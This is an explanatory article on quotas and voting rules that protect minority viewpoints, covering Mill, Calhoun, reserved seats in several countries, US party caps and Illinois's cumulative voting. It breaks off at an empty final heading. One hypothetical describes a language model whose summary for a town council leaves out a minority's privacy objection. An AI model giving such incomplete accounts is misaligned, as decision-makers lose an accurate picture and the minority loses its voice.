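# Quotas for minority viewpoints in collective decisions

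## What is a minority-viewpoint quota for?

A minority-viewpoint quota, or viewpoint quota, is a rule that guarantees people who hold a less common opinion a minimum share of a collective decision. The share may consist of places on the deciding body, votes, speaking time, or space in what the body produces. Examples include a law that caps how many members of a commission may come from one party and a parliamentary rule that gives the opposition a fixed number of days to set the agenda. These quotas are in tension with majority rule, and their defenders have had different aims for them.

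Suppose a town of 100 voters elects a council of nine. On the questions that divide the town, 75 voters take one side and 25 the other. Each voter has nine votes, at most one per candidate, and the nine candidates with the most votes win. Each side runs nine candidates, and its voters vote for all nine. Every candidate of the larger side then gets 75 votes and every candidate of the smaller side gets 25, so the larger side takes all nine seats, even though nobody cheated and every voter cast the same number of votes. The larger side would also take every seat if the split were 51 to 49.

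### Losing once and losing every time

Somebody has to lose any divided vote, so losing one is not an injury in itself, but it matters a good deal whether the same people always lose. Suppose a town of 100 voters holds ten referendums and each one splits 75 to 25. If the sides reshuffle at random each time, a voter loses two or three of the ten on average and has about a one in a million chance of losing them all. If the sides never change, the same 25 people lose all ten and the other 75 never lose. Both cases produce 250 individual defeats. The 25 who always lose are a persistent minority, meaning a group whose members are outvoted together on issue after issue.

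On a strictly procedural view, that outcome is not unfair, because everyone had an equal vote. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, replies that the majoritarian view of democracy leaves out the power of numbers, and so cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. A voter with many like-minded neighbours has more power than a voter with few allies, even though their ballots count equally. A Duke University thesis, *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*, focuses instead on whether such people have a voice in politics. The two diagnoses call for different remedies, and two nineteenth-century writers had already disagreed on roughly this point.

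### Mill's share of the seats

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted that the majority in an assembly must overrule the minority. But he argued that the minority should still have members there, asking, "must the majority have all the votes, the minority none?" He wanted representation to be proportional, so that a quarter of the voters would have about a quarter of the representatives. In a council of nine, that comes to 2.25 seats, or two in practice.

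To get there he endorsed a plan by Thomas Hare. Divide the number of voters by the number of seats, which gives just over 11 in the town, and let any group of that size combine to return a member, wherever its members live. The 25 can do so twice, with about three voters to spare. (Mill called this number the "quota". Like the slightly smaller Droop quota that many later systems use, it is the price of a seat in votes, a different thing from a reserved share.)

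Mill also argued that shutting out the minority cheats the majority. Suppose the all-majority council passes a measure by 5 to 4, and the 75 majority voters divide in the same proportion, with about 42 in favour and 33 opposed. If the 25 minority voters also oppose it, the council has passed a measure that about 58 of the 100 voters reject. If the minority had its two seats, the other seven councillors would split about 4 to 3, the two minority councillors would join the three opponents, and the measure would fail by 5 to 4.

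But this result depends on the larger side splitting. If the 75 vote together, the smaller side still loses under Mill's reform, by 7 to 2 instead of 9 to 0.

The only reply he took seriously was that a view that loses in one district wins in another, so the results even out. In a town with nine wards, this would work if the 25 happened to live together in two of them, but they would lose every ward if they were scattered across all nine.

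### Calhoun's veto, and whom it served

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and vice-president of the United States, did not think a proportional share of seats was enough. His argument in *Union and Liberty*, a modern collection that includes his posthumous *Disquisition on Government* of 1851, starts from the claim that people by nature feel what affects them directly more strongly than what affects others, so those who hold power will abuse it unless something stops them. Elections make officials answer to the voters, but they also pass the temptation to abuse power on to the majority. Because government taxes the community and spends the proceeds on a part of it, interests always have something to gain by combining until one coalition is large enough to govern.

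He also did not think that taking turns in office would help, because he thought a majority that expects to lose power soon has more reason to exploit its position. If he was right, the difference between losing once and losing repeatedly is less reassuring than it looked, because each change of government brings a new set of victims.

Calhoun's remedy was to count votes by interest. A "numerical majority" is a majority of the whole community, counted as one unit. A "concurrent majority" requires the consent of every major interest, each deciding by its own majority. Each interest gets either a concurring voice in making the laws or a veto on carrying them out. In the town, a measure would need the approval of the 75 and, separately, of the 25. This is a much stronger guarantee than two seats, but it raises the worry that nothing would ever pass. Calhoun answered that when something must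 be done, and only unanimous consent can do it, necessity will force a compromise.

The historical test of the mutual veto is unfavorable, though imperfect. Myers and Read recount in *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* that South Carolina declared federal tariff laws void within its borders, and President Andrew Jackson threatened to send soldiers. The state backed down, and Congress passed a compromise tariff in 1833, but the threat of invasion had as much to do with the compromise as any mutual veto. Liberty Fund's *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021) treats Calhoun's diagnosis of majority rule as perceptive but his remedy as unworkable.

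The same essay raises the question of why white slaveholders counted as a minority in need of protection when the people they enslaved did not. In *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States*, Calhoun maintained that the country already ran on the concurrent majority, with the states as its constituent parts. The editor of that text notes that in practice this meant a southern veto over any attempt to regulate slavery. Calhoun's exclusion of the enslaved was deliberate. In a passage from his *Disquisition on Government* reprinted by Teaching American History, he called liberty "a reward to be earned" and denied that all peoples were equally entitled to it. In a debate with Myers, Read concludes that the theory defended only relatively privileged minorities, though the two wrote to illustrate historical positions, not to state their own views.

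Calhoun's system is flawed, as well as his character. He assumed that everyone inside an interest wants the same from government, so that each person can trust the interest's own majority to speak for them. But the southern interest acted through the state, and the enslaved people within it had no part in the state's decisions and every reason to oppose them. He also conceded that a workable system might consult only "a few great and prominent interests", which means somebody has to choose them. A veto protects whoever already has the standing to be counted, and the theory gives no grounds for granting it to one group rather than another.

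Very different people can use this reasoning. The description of Read's *Majority Rule versus Consensus* lists *The Tyranny of the Majority*, by the American legal scholar Lani Guinier, among the modern works that advocate consensus over majority rule.

### Fairness and better decisions

Mill also had a reason for wanting minority members in Parliament that has little to do with fairness to people who would otherwise always lose. In *Of True and False Democracy*, the chapter that also contains his fairness argument, he wrote that the majority's representatives would have to speak and vote in the presence of their critics. They would then have to give reasons instead of assuming they were right, as people can when their audience already agrees, and Mill thought they would occasionally discover that they were wrong.

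John Stuart Mill called the wider service that minority representation provides the "function of Antagonism". He argued that the strongest power in any society tends to become the only one, and that improvement stops once it has no rival. He drew on a broad sweep of history but did not test the claim. The minority he had in mind was the educated few, whom he expected to have more influence in debate than their numbers alone would give them. His claim that an articulate elite would sharpen parliamentary argument is narrower than the claim that any dissenting group would.

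Different rules can suit the two aims. Suppose the 25 oppose a new bridge because a few of them know that the riverbank is soft. Letting one engineer speak for ten minutes may improve the decision as much as two council seats would, whether or not her side usually wins. Even a view that only two voters hold might be worth hearing for the same reason.

Suppose instead that the 25 live in the district that floods, and that the council has voted against drainage there nine years in a row. The councillors have already heard the case, so instead of another hearing, these residents need a veto, a share of the budget, or members who can trade votes with a divided majority.

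Different evidence is also relevant to each aim. If experiments showed that exposure to dissent does not improve a group's judgement, that would seriously weaken the argument that quotas lead to better decisions, but it would not affect the argument that they are fair.

### Opinions and identities

Most of the world's political quotas are group quotas, which guarantee places to members of a social group whatever their opinions. *Electoral quotas and group representation* (Krook, 2020) counts group quotas for women in more than 130 countries and for other groups, such as those defined by caste, language or religion, in about 40. Some are reserved seats, which only a member or representative of the named group may hold.

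The political theorist Anne Phillips supplied the standard terms for the difference between viewpoint quotas and group quotas. *The Politics of Presence* (Phillips 1998, first published in 1995) describes a "politics of ideas", in which voters hold representatives to account for declared policies and it hardly matters who voices them. A viewpoint quota fits this model. A group quota fits a politics of presence, in which it does matter who voices the policies and, in Krook's summary, representatives as a whole should mirror the population in relevant characteristics.

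Reserving a seat for a group does not guarantee representation for a viewpoint, because the group's members may disagree. For example, a town with 100 voters might reserve one council seat for a language community of 30. Of these 30, 18 share the minority opinion and 12 side with the majority. Another 7 voters hold the minority opinion but are outside the community.

If the town fills the seat by lot, someone with the minority opinion gets it six times in ten. If only the community votes (a separate electorate), the 18 can elect one of their own. If all 100 vote (a joint electorate), the 75 can elect whichever of the 12 they prefer, in which case the minority opinion gains nothing from a seat apparently made for it. The 7 outsiders cannot hold the seat under any of these methods. Identity is therefore a proxy for opinion, and its accuracy depends on the group, the question and the method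 of choosing.

In a conversation with Asenbaum, published in 2023 as *The politics of presence revisited*, Phillips rejected the idea that "any woman would do" and said that generalisations about women and men fail almost as soon as someone makes them. She also insisted that presence and ideas "are not exclusive alternatives".

Her reasons for wanting group members present go beyond predicting their votes. She argues that the makeup of an assembly shows who counts as a full member of society, and that representing ideas alone cannot address political exclusion. A group quota may therefore serve its purpose even if it does not change the balance of opinion.

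A viewpoint quota needs its own justification and cannot simply rely on the one that supports seats for a caste or an indigenous people. Krook reports four criteria that the political theorist Melissa Williams proposed for groups with a claim to guaranteed representation: inequality follows the lines of the group, members do not usually experience membership as voluntary, they do not experience it as changeable, and the wider society attaches negative meanings to it. Opinions fit these criteria badly, because people adopt and drop them, and the point of a debate is that some participants might change theirs.

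### Where a guarantee can act

Whatever it protects, a guarantee has to take hold somewhere in the decision, and there are four points at which it can.

A minority-viewpoint quota can determine who is a member, as when a town reserves two of its nine council seats for the smaller side. It can determine who is heard. For example, all nine councillors might come from the larger side but have to listen to a speaker for the smaller side before every vote. It can also determine whose votes are needed to pass a measure. Under a double majority, a measure needs a majority of the whole body and a majority or set share of a named group, for instance five of the nine councillors, including at least one of the two from the smaller side. Finally, a quota can determine what the final output contains, for example by requiring that the published decision include the minority's reasons, or that a quarter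 of the parks budget go to projects the smaller side chooses.

Protecting a minority viewpoint at one stage of a decision does little to protect it at the others. Two members facing a bloc of seven that always votes together have seats and can speak and vote, but they have no voting power because their votes never change the result. People can also publish a dissent without having a seat. Mill's scheme affects who becomes a member and therefore who is heard, while Calhoun's affects whose vote counts.

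Neither of them had much reason to consider the output separately, because the members of a parliament write it themselves. In an AI-mediated value decision, the members may not write the output. The term covers any decision about what is good, fair or permitted in which an AI system gathers, combines or represents people's views, or makes the choice itself.

Suppose the council must decide whether the town's care home may put cameras in residents' bedrooms. It invites comments from all 100 voters, and the councillors read only a one-page summary written by a language model. Seventy-five voters want the cameras for safety, and twenty-five object that old people are entitled to undress in private. The model writes that voters support cameras with appropriate safeguards, and leaves out the objection about privacy.

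The 25 commenters took part on equal terms, and the software processed every word they wrote, but their objection never reached the people who decide. Reserving two council seats would help only if those two members happened to know what the page left out. Requiring the page to include any position held by a quarter of the commenters, with its reasons, would address the omission directly.

The majority's preferences may also have entered the model before anyone in the town wrote a comment, if its developer used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce answers that score well on a learned prediction of human raters' preferences.

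## How do reserved seats and minority-party rules work?

Most legal guarantees for minorities govern who sits on a body and leave the rest to ordinary politics. Whoever drafts one has to decide who counts as the minority, who votes for the seats, how many seats there are, when the arrangement ends and who settles disputes. Countries have made these choices so differently that two systems with "reserved seats" may have little in common.

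### Who is entitled

Slovenia's constitution gives the Italian and Hungarian communities one seat each in the 90-seat National Assembly, regardless of their size. In the 2002 census, 2,258 people declared themselves Italian and 6,243 Hungarian, in a country of about two million, so neither community would get a seat in a strictly proportional assembly. The same census counted nearly 39,000 Serbs and more than 35,000 Croats, who have no reserved seat. The difference exists because the Italians and Hungarians have long lived in particular districts near the borders, while most of the Serbs and Croats came from elsewhere in Yugoslavia before it broke up.

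A closed list of protected interests is hard to abuse, because nobody can argue for a place on it at election time. But Calhoun's theory left open who chooses the interests that deserve protection, and a closed list settles that question by decree.

Romania's constitution guarantees one seat in the Chamber of Deputies to an organisation representing any national minority if it fails to win a seat in the ordinary way. Each minority can be represented by only one organisation. After the 2024 election, 19 of the 331 deputies held such seats.

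A group offered reserved seats may not want them. In 1931, when British officials and Indian leaders were negotiating seats in India's future legislatures, three women's organisations wrote to the British prime minister to refuse any reservation for women. They wanted to enter "through the open door of ordinary election", according to Hindustan Times' *95 years ago, women's groups in India said no to reserved seats* (2026). A government committee still rejected reserved seats in legislatures in 1974, and its majority argued that women were not a community. The women's movement came to support reserved seats only later, partly because a one-third quota in local councils, which Parliament passed in 1992, had brought in nearly a million women.

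### Who votes

The best-known dispute over reserved seats was about who should elect their members, the group alone or the whole electorate. In August 1932 the British government announced the Communal Award, its scheme for dividing legislative seats among India's communities. Muslims, Sikhs and several smaller communities got separate electorates. The "Depressed Classes", the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable, got special constituencies in which only they could vote, and they could also vote in the general constituencies.

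Mohandas Gandhi, then in prison near Poona, began a fast to the death against the special constituencies, which he thought would permanently separate the Depressed Classes from other Hindus. Their leading representative, the lawyer B. R. Ambedkar, feared that in a joint electorate the other castes would elect whichever Depressed Classes candidate gave them the least trouble.

With Gandhi's life at stake, Ambedkar gave way within days in return for concessions. *The Poona Pact* of September 1932 reserved 148 seats in the provincial legislatures, about twice the 71 in the Award, and put all of them under joint electorates. As a safeguard, the Depressed Classes voters in each constituency would first hold a primary, and the top four candidates would then stand before the general electorate. The primary system was to last ten years, according to EBSCO.

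The safeguard was weaker than it sounds, because the majority could still choose the community's member. In the town's language community of 30, 18 hold the minority opinion and 12 side with the majority. If each of them casts a single vote in a primary for four places, seven votes guarantee a place, because four other candidates cannot each get seven of the remaining 23. The 12 can therefore get a favourite onto the panel on their own, and the town's 75 majority voters can elect that favourite in the general vote. A panel with only one place would have protected the 18 better, because they would have chosen the member themselves and the general vote would have been a formality.

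Independent India kept the joint electorate and dropped the primary. Only a member of a Scheduled Caste (the official term that replaced "Depressed Classes") may stand in a constituency reserved for Scheduled Castes, but all eligible residents can vote. The same rule applies to seats reserved for the Scheduled Tribes, a separate list of mostly indigenous communities.

New Zealand does almost the reverse of India, which restricts who may stand but not who may vote. It has seven Māori electorates, and voters of Māori descent choose whether to register on the Māori roll or the general one, as etos.media's *Neuseeland* (2026) explains. Only people on the Māori roll vote in the Māori electorates, but since 1967 the candidates have not had to be Māori. India's rule secures what Phillips called presence, since a member of the group will be in the chamber. New Zealand's rule does more to represent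 the opinions that prevail within the group, because outsiders have no say in who speaks for it.

Countries also differ in who can vote for the guaranteed seats and whether those voters keep their ordinary vote. A New Zealander who joins the Māori roll gives up a vote in the local general electorate. Members of Slovenia's Italian and Hungarian minorities vote twice, once with everybody else and once for their own deputy, and the country's Constitutional Court accepted this departure from equal voting in 1998. In Romania, voters anywhere in the country can support a minority organisation's list, so an organisation can collect far more votes than its minority has members. Romanians use the term "ethno-business" for claiming a minority identity to get the seat.

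### How many seats

India reserves seats for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes in proportion to their population. Of the 543 seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, 84 are reserved for Scheduled Castes and 47 for Scheduled Tribes. Scheduled Castes have 15.5% of the seats and were 16.6% of the population in the 2011 census, while Scheduled Tribes have 8.7% of the seats and were 8.6% of the population, according to Business Standard's *Delimitation Bill*. The number is calculated state by state, so if Scheduled Castes make up a fifth of a state with 30 seats, six of those seats are reserved for them.

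The location of reserved seats matters too. According to Hindustan Times' *The steps from Parliament's vote to a redrawn map*, the rules for the next redrawing place seats for Scheduled Tribes, as far as practicable, where the tribes' share of the population is largest, while seats for Scheduled Castes must also be spread across the state. Because Scheduled Castes live scattered among other communities, other people cast most of the votes in most of the constituencies reserved for them, as Ambedkar feared.

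In New Zealand, the number of Māori seats depends partly on how many people choose the Māori electoral roll. Officials divide the Māori electoral population, which rises as more people join that roll, by the average population of a general electorate in the South Island. The country had four Māori seats from the 1860s until it adopted this formula in the 1990s, and it had seven by 2002. Māori make up about 17.5% of the population, according to The Straits Times' *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand’s political landscape*, and seven seats are about 5% of the current Parliament. But many Māori are on the general roll, and Māori members also enter Parliament through general electorates and party lists.

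Romania gives one seat to each qualifying minority, regardless of its size. To qualify, a minority's organisation needs only 5% of the average number of votes per ordinary deputy. If nine million people cast valid votes for about 310 deputies, the average is roughly 29,000, so the organisation needs about 1,450 votes.

### India's reservation for women

On 3 December 2026 India's Parliament passed three bills intended to bring reserved seats for women into effect. A 2023 constitutional amendment had already set aside a third of the seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, and the state assemblies for 15 years, but only after a new census and a redrawing of constituencies. In April 2026 the government tried to bring the reservation in sooner but fell 54 votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the Lok Sabha. The December version passed there by 363 votes to 166, ten more than necessary,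 and then by 177 to 65 in the upper house, as India TV's *Delimitation Bill clears both Houses with two-thirds majority* (2026) reports.

The new package drops the wait for a fresh census and adds 50% to every state's seats, which would take the Lok Sabha from 543 members to about 815. The third reserved for women would be about 272 seats, roughly the number added, so men could still compete for as many seats as before. Women won 74 seats in 2024, about 14% of the house.

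The seats for Scheduled Castes and Tribes would grow as well, though ministers gave different figures. The home minister, Amit Shah, promised a rise of 50%, from 131 to about 197. A junior minister said 206, according to Hindustan Times' *Shah leads Centre’s defence of delimitation framework* (2026). That figure is close to what the 2011 population shares would give in a house of 815. A third of these seats would go to women from the same groups. Women from the other disadvantaged castes would get no separate share, and the demand for one held up earlier bills for years.

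No woman has yet won a seat under the law. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must ratify the amendment, and Rediff's *Women's quota for 2029* (2026) notes that the constitution gives them no deadline. The president must then sign it, the government must choose a starting date, and a commission must draw the new map. The previous commission began work in 2002, and its map came into force in most states only in February 2008. The next commission will have to work much faster, because the current Lok Sabha's term ends in June 2029.

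A delay would use up part of the guarantee's 15-year term, which began in April 2026, when the government brought the 2023 law into force. The guarantee lapses in April 2041 unless Parliament extends it. If elections keep to a five-year cycle, it will cover the Lok Sabha elections of 2029, 2034 and 2039. If the map isn't ready for the 2029 election, women will have reserved seats in only two of those elections.

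### When the guarantee ends

An end date makes a legislature decide again whether to keep the rule. India's reservation for Scheduled Castes and Tribes began in 1950 with a term of ten years, and Parliament has renewed it every time, most recently until January 2030. Until 2020 the president could also nominate two Anglo-Indians (people of mixed British and Indian descent) to the Lok Sabha, but Parliament chose not to renew that power when it extended the other reservations.

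New Zealand's Māori seats also began as a temporary measure, created in 1867 for five years. Parliament extended them and then dropped the end date. But they have less legal protection than the general electorates. Changing several central provisions of the electoral law requires a 75% vote in Parliament or a referendum, while an ordinary majority in Parliament can repeal the section that creates the Māori seats.

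The seats survived the election of 7 November 2026, but their future is uncertain. The three parties that governed before the election disagree about them. National, the largest, favours keeping them. New Zealand First wants a binding referendum on them, according to *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026). ACT's leader, David Seymour, has said he may ask for one in November 2027. Together the three parties have 65 of the 130 seats in parliament, one short of a majority, so they need the support of Opportunity, a newcomer. *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) reported that the talks were still open on 1 December.

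In a survey of 613 enrolled Māori voters before the election, 74% wanted the seats to be permanent and 16% did not (Te Ao Māori News, *Where does the public currently stand on Te Tiriti rights*, 2026). In a national referendum, an electorate in which Māori are a minority would in effect decide whether the separate Māori seats continue.

ACT's latest argument for abolishing the Māori seats concerns how they interact with proportional representation. New Zealanders have one vote for a local member and one for a party, and the party vote normally fixes each party's total number of seats. But if a party wins more local seats than its party vote entitles it to, it keeps the extra ones, and Parliament grows beyond 120 members. Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party) asked its supporters to give it their local vote but give their party vote to its allies. It won five of the seven Māori seats, and four of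 these were extra, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori voters halted Government’s trajectory, says Debbie Ngarewa-Packer* (2026).

Seymour called the Māori seats the immediate cause of the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the preliminary count, which gave National seven extra seats and Te Pāti Māori four. RNZ's *ACT eyes referendum on abolishing Māori seats in coalition talks* (2026) reports that he also conceded the underlying problem would remain without the Māori seats. Any party that is strong locally can split its vote in this way, but a group with its own electorates is unusually well placed to do it, and a reserved seat can then give the group more than a proportional share.

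### When people dispute the seat

When a minority is guaranteed one seat, its candidates may dispute who gets it. In Romania's 2000 election an organisation of the Italian minority qualified for its single seat, and two of its candidates had a claim. Mircea Grosaru had won more votes nationwide, but the election authorities gave the seat to a colleague who had done better in a single constituency. No court would hear Grosaru's complaint. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had violated his right to stand for election, because the law did not make clear which count mattered and he had no impartial body to appeal to.

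Romania's rules also favour the organisation that already holds the seat. A rival without a seat in Parliament must show that its membership equals at least 15% of the people who declared that minority identity at the last census, whereas the incumbent does not have to. This requirement discourages impostors, but also makes it hard for members of a minority to replace an organisation that has stopped representing them.

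In India, disputes are more likely to be about where the reserved constituencies go. The commission must publish its proposals and hold public hearings in every state. The members of Parliament and state legislators attached to it can record their dissent but cannot vote. According to Rediff, nobody can challenge the final orders in court, so a community has to object before the commission issues them.

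### Party as a stand-in for opinion

These seats all belong to groups that people are mostly born into. Few legislatures reserve seats for an opinion as such, since an official would have to check what members believe. Party affiliation is the closest substitute that an official can verify. People choose it, it is often on public record, and it gives some indication of their views on many questions.

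American law takes party into account mainly by capping how many seats one party may hold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law firm Cooley points out in *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* that the usual three-to-two split is a custom, so the cap does not guarantee the other party two seats.

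The statute limits how many seats the largest party can hold but doesn't reserve seats for any other party. Three Republicans and two Democrats satisfy it, but so do three Republicans and two independents who agree with them, or three Republicans and two vacancies. When Cooley's post appeared, in the week after a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026, the SEC had three Republicans and no Democrats. The president had no duty to replace a departing Republican with a Democrat.

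A second rule supported the custom for most of a century. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to bar the president from dismissing members of such commissions without good cause, so a commissioner from the opposing party could usually expect to serve a full term. In 2025 President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and she sued.

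The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, overruled the 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules with the force of law and collects civil penalties for breaking them. The Constitution gives that power to the president, they reasoned, so the president must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Court therefore held that the law protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause was unconstitutional.

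The decision concerned removal and left the caps on appointments in place, but it weakens their practical effect. If a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, the president can now dismiss those two and leave their seats empty, and the commission will still comply with its cap.

The caps may not last either. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" the president "with those with whom he cannot work". A cap rules out some of the people a president might prefer, though it does not force any particular person on him. Cooley notes that some lawyers already think the caps are vulnerable.

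### Minority-party seats in local government

The ruling concerns the president's power over federal officers, so it does not affect the caps on elected local bodies. On most state and local boards in Connecticut, a single party may hold at most two of three seats, four of five, five of seven or six of nine, and two-thirds of the seats on larger boards. Boards elected by district and some others are exempt. If a party's candidates win more seats than the cap allows, officials seat those with the most votes up to the limit and give the remaining seats to the next candidates from outside the party.

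Suppose each side in the town of 100 voters is a party. The larger one would take six of the nine council seats and the smaller one three, which is more than Mill's principle would give it. The smaller party would get the same three seats whether it had 49 voters or five. Because the cap ignores the minority's size, the smallest minorities get the most seats relative to their number of voters.

A party label is also easier to change than a caste or a mother tongue. Connecticut prevents last-minute switches by counting voters who leave a party as members for another three months. But a person who stands solely as another party's candidate counts as belonging to that party, regardless of their party registration. A small party that is friendly to the majority can therefore compete for the minority's seats.

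Philadelphia's city council has 17 members, seven of whom represent the whole city. A party may nominate only five candidates for those seven seats, and each voter has five votes, so at least two seats go to people from outside the largest party. For decades, those two seats went to Republicans. The Working Families Party, which is to the left of the Democrats, won one in 2019 and the other in 2023, leaving Republicans with a single seat on the council.

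Under the same kind of rule, the town's larger party may nominate seven candidates for the nine seats, and every voter has seven votes. If 26 of the party's 75 voters each give one vote to each of two friendly outsiders, the outsiders get 26 votes apiece and beat the smaller party's candidates, who have 25. Each of the seven official nominees still gets at least 49. The larger side fills all nine seats without breaking the cap.

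Washington DC's rule has the same weakness, although majority-party politicians there exploit it by becoming independents rather than by using a second party. Five of the 13 council members, including the chair, represent the whole city, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. About three-quarters of the city's voters are registered Democrats, so Democrats who want one of the other two seats have a reason to leave the party. Michael Brown, whose father had chaired the Democratic National Committee, re-registered as an independent and won in 2008. Kenyan McDuffie, who was then a Democratic council member for one of the city's wards, did the same in 2022. No Republican has served on the council since January 2009.

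A longer waiting period would slow such switches, but it would not change who elects people to these seats. In both cities, as in India's reserved constituencies, the whole electorate votes, so the majority can choose which minority candidates win.

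## Can a minority win its share without being named in the law?

Some voting rules protect minorities without mentioning any party, caste or language. They give a seat to any group of voters that is large enough and votes together, so no official has to list the groups that qualify and outsiders can't pick the group's members for it.

### What a seat costs in votes

Suppose the town fills its nine council seats by giving each of its 100 voters a single vote. A candidate with 11 votes cannot lose, because nine rivals would need at least 99 votes between them to tie and only 89 are left. A candidate with ten votes could end up in a ten-way tie, so 11 is the smallest number that guarantees a seat. This number is called the Droop quota, after the English lawyer Henry Droop. It equals the number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one. The 25 voters on the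 smaller side have enough votes for two quotas, with three left over, and the 75 on the larger side have enough for six, with nine left over.

With a single vote each, though, the 25 have to organise. If 20 of them vote for their favourite candidate and only five for the next, the second seat is probably lost. The single transferable vote (STV) solves this by having voters rank the candidates. Anyone who reaches the quota wins a seat, and the votes above the quota pass to the next choices on those ballots. When no surplus is left, the candidate in last place drops out, and that candidate's ballots also pass to their next choices.

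Suppose all 25 rank Ana first, Ben second and Carla third. Ana has 25 votes and needs 11, so 14 pass to Ben. He also needs 11, so three pass to Carla. Six candidates from the larger side reach the quota, and a seventh gets the nine votes left over. Carla drops out with her three, and the seventh candidate takes the last seat. The council splits 7 to 2, the proportion that Mill wanted. The 25 could have split their first choices among five candidates and still won two seats, as long as each voter in the group ranked all five above everyone else.

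### More votes on one candidate, or fewer votes each

Cumulative voting gives the same result without rankings. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats, here nine, and may give several or all of them to one candidate. The 25 voters then have 225 votes in total, and the 75 have 675.

If the 25 minority voters divide their votes between two candidates, one gets 113 and the other 112. To tie or beat the second, the larger side would need eight candidates with at least 112 votes each, or 896 votes in all, but it has only 675. The minority cannot win a third seat if the larger side votes sensibly, because three minority candidates would get 75 votes each, while the larger side can give seven candidates 96 each.

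Both sides have to back the right number of candidates. If the 25 voters spread their votes evenly over nine candidates, each candidate gets 25 votes and the group can lose every seat, as it did under the ordinary rule. If the 75 put all their votes on five candidates, the 25 can win the other four seats by giving four candidates about 56 votes each. So cumulative voting works best for groups that have someone to tell their supporters how to vote.

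Limited voting gives each voter fewer votes than there are seats, with at most one vote per candidate. With v votes each and k seats, a group is sure of one seat if its share of the voters is more than v/(v + k). The reason is that everyone in the group can vote for the same candidate, while the other voters have to spread v votes each over k candidates to shut that candidate out. The protection weakens quickly as v rises:

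| Votes per voter (nine seats) | Voters needed to be sure of one seat | Seats the 25 are sure of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 0 |
| 7 | 44 | 0 |
| 9 | 51 | 0 |

In Philadelphia, with five votes for seven seats, the threshold is five-twelfths, or about 42%.

### Illinois, 1870 to 1980

The longest test of cumulative voting in a legislature took place in the Illinois House of Representatives. After the Civil War, Republicans controlled the northern half of the state and Democrats the southern half, and the weaker party in each half won few seats. At the constitutional convention of 1870, a committee led by Joseph Medill, the owner of the *Chicago Tribune*, proposed three-member districts in which each voter would have three votes. A party with more than a quarter of a district's voters could then be sure of one seat.

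Under cumulative voting, the two main parties in Illinois each won roughly their share of seats in the state House. *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970*, a chapter in a special report by the state politics magazine Illinois Issues, records that only five of the 25 Democrats in the House of 1867 came from the north. After the first election under the new rule, 36 of 67 did. In 1928 the Republican candidate for president won 57% of the state's vote, and his party took 60% of the state House but 79% of the state's seats in Congress, which had single-member districts. A later chapter, *The effects of the cutback*, finds that the average gap between vote share and seat share from 1972 to 1980 was 0.8 percentage points in the House and 3.0 in the state Senate, which also had single-member districts.

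Smaller parties won few seats. In 1906 the Prohibition, Socialist and Labor parties together won 15% of the vote but only three House seats, less than 2% of the total. Winning a quarter of the vote in one district is hard for a party whose supporters are spread across a state.

The parties also learned to nominate only as many candidates as they could elect. In a three-seat district with three votes per voter, a party with 60 supporters has 180 votes and a party with 40 has 120. The larger party is sure of two seats if it runs two candidates. If it runs three, they get 60 votes each, and the smaller party can tie them with two candidates of its own. The safe choice was for one party to nominate two people and the other to nominate one, which left voters with three names for three seats. Illinois Issues reports that this happened in 55% of House contests from 1916 to 1934.

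The state's 1970 constitution partly fixed the problem of uncontested elections by barring parties from nominating fewer than two candidates per district. Between 1972 and 1980, only 4% of House contests had just three candidates for three seats, while 7% of Senate contests had a single candidate. By the end of the decade, however, some nominees had begun to withdraw shortly before the election, which left three candidates for three seats in seven of the 59 districts in 1980.

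Cumulative voting ended because of a pay rise. In November 1978, just after an election, legislators raised their own salaries by 40% and overrode the governor's veto within hours. *The pay raise and the petitions* describes how the activist Patrick Quinn used public anger over the raise to campaign for a constitutional amendment that would cut the House from 177 members to 118 and replace cumulative voting with single-member districts. A drive for the same two changes had failed to collect enough signatures in 1974, when there was no such scandal.

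The amendment passed in November 1980 with 68.8% of the votes cast on it, according to *The passage of the cutback amendment*. This is weak evidence of what people thought of cumulative voting, because the ballot combined abolishing it with reducing the number of politicians. Also, 37% of those who went to the polls skipped the question, and a majority had voted to keep the system in 1970.

A decade later, the political scientist David Everson, who had co-written the special report, checked its predictions in *The Cutback at 10* (1991). He found that the change had not saved money or made elections more competitive. Incumbents who ran between 1984 and 1990 won 97% of the time, up from 95% in the last three elections under cumulative voting. Contrary to the warnings of the amendment's opponents, the share of House members who were Black rose from about 8% to about 12%.

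The opponents were right about one group, the Chicago Republicans and suburban Democrats, who had often voted against their own parties. This group almost disappeared, and party leaders gained control. Everson could not separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the new district map, which Democrats drew in 1981.

His figures on Black members cover only the last years of the system. FairVote's *Black Representation Under Cumulative Voting in IL*, by a group that campaigns for proportional voting, goes back to 1900 and argues that Black candidates won House seats earlier than they would have in single-member districts. Black representation in the Senate did lag far behind the House until the mid-1960s, when court rulings forced the state to redraw its districts. The two findings are compatible, since cumulative voting may have mattered most when the district maps were worst.

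The city of Peoria adopted cumulative voting for some of its council seats to settle a lawsuit under the Voting Rights Act, and FairVote's *Fair representation voting in Illinois* reports that the council voted in 2011 to keep it. In Peoria County, 87% of voters had supported the 1980 amendment.

### Justified representation

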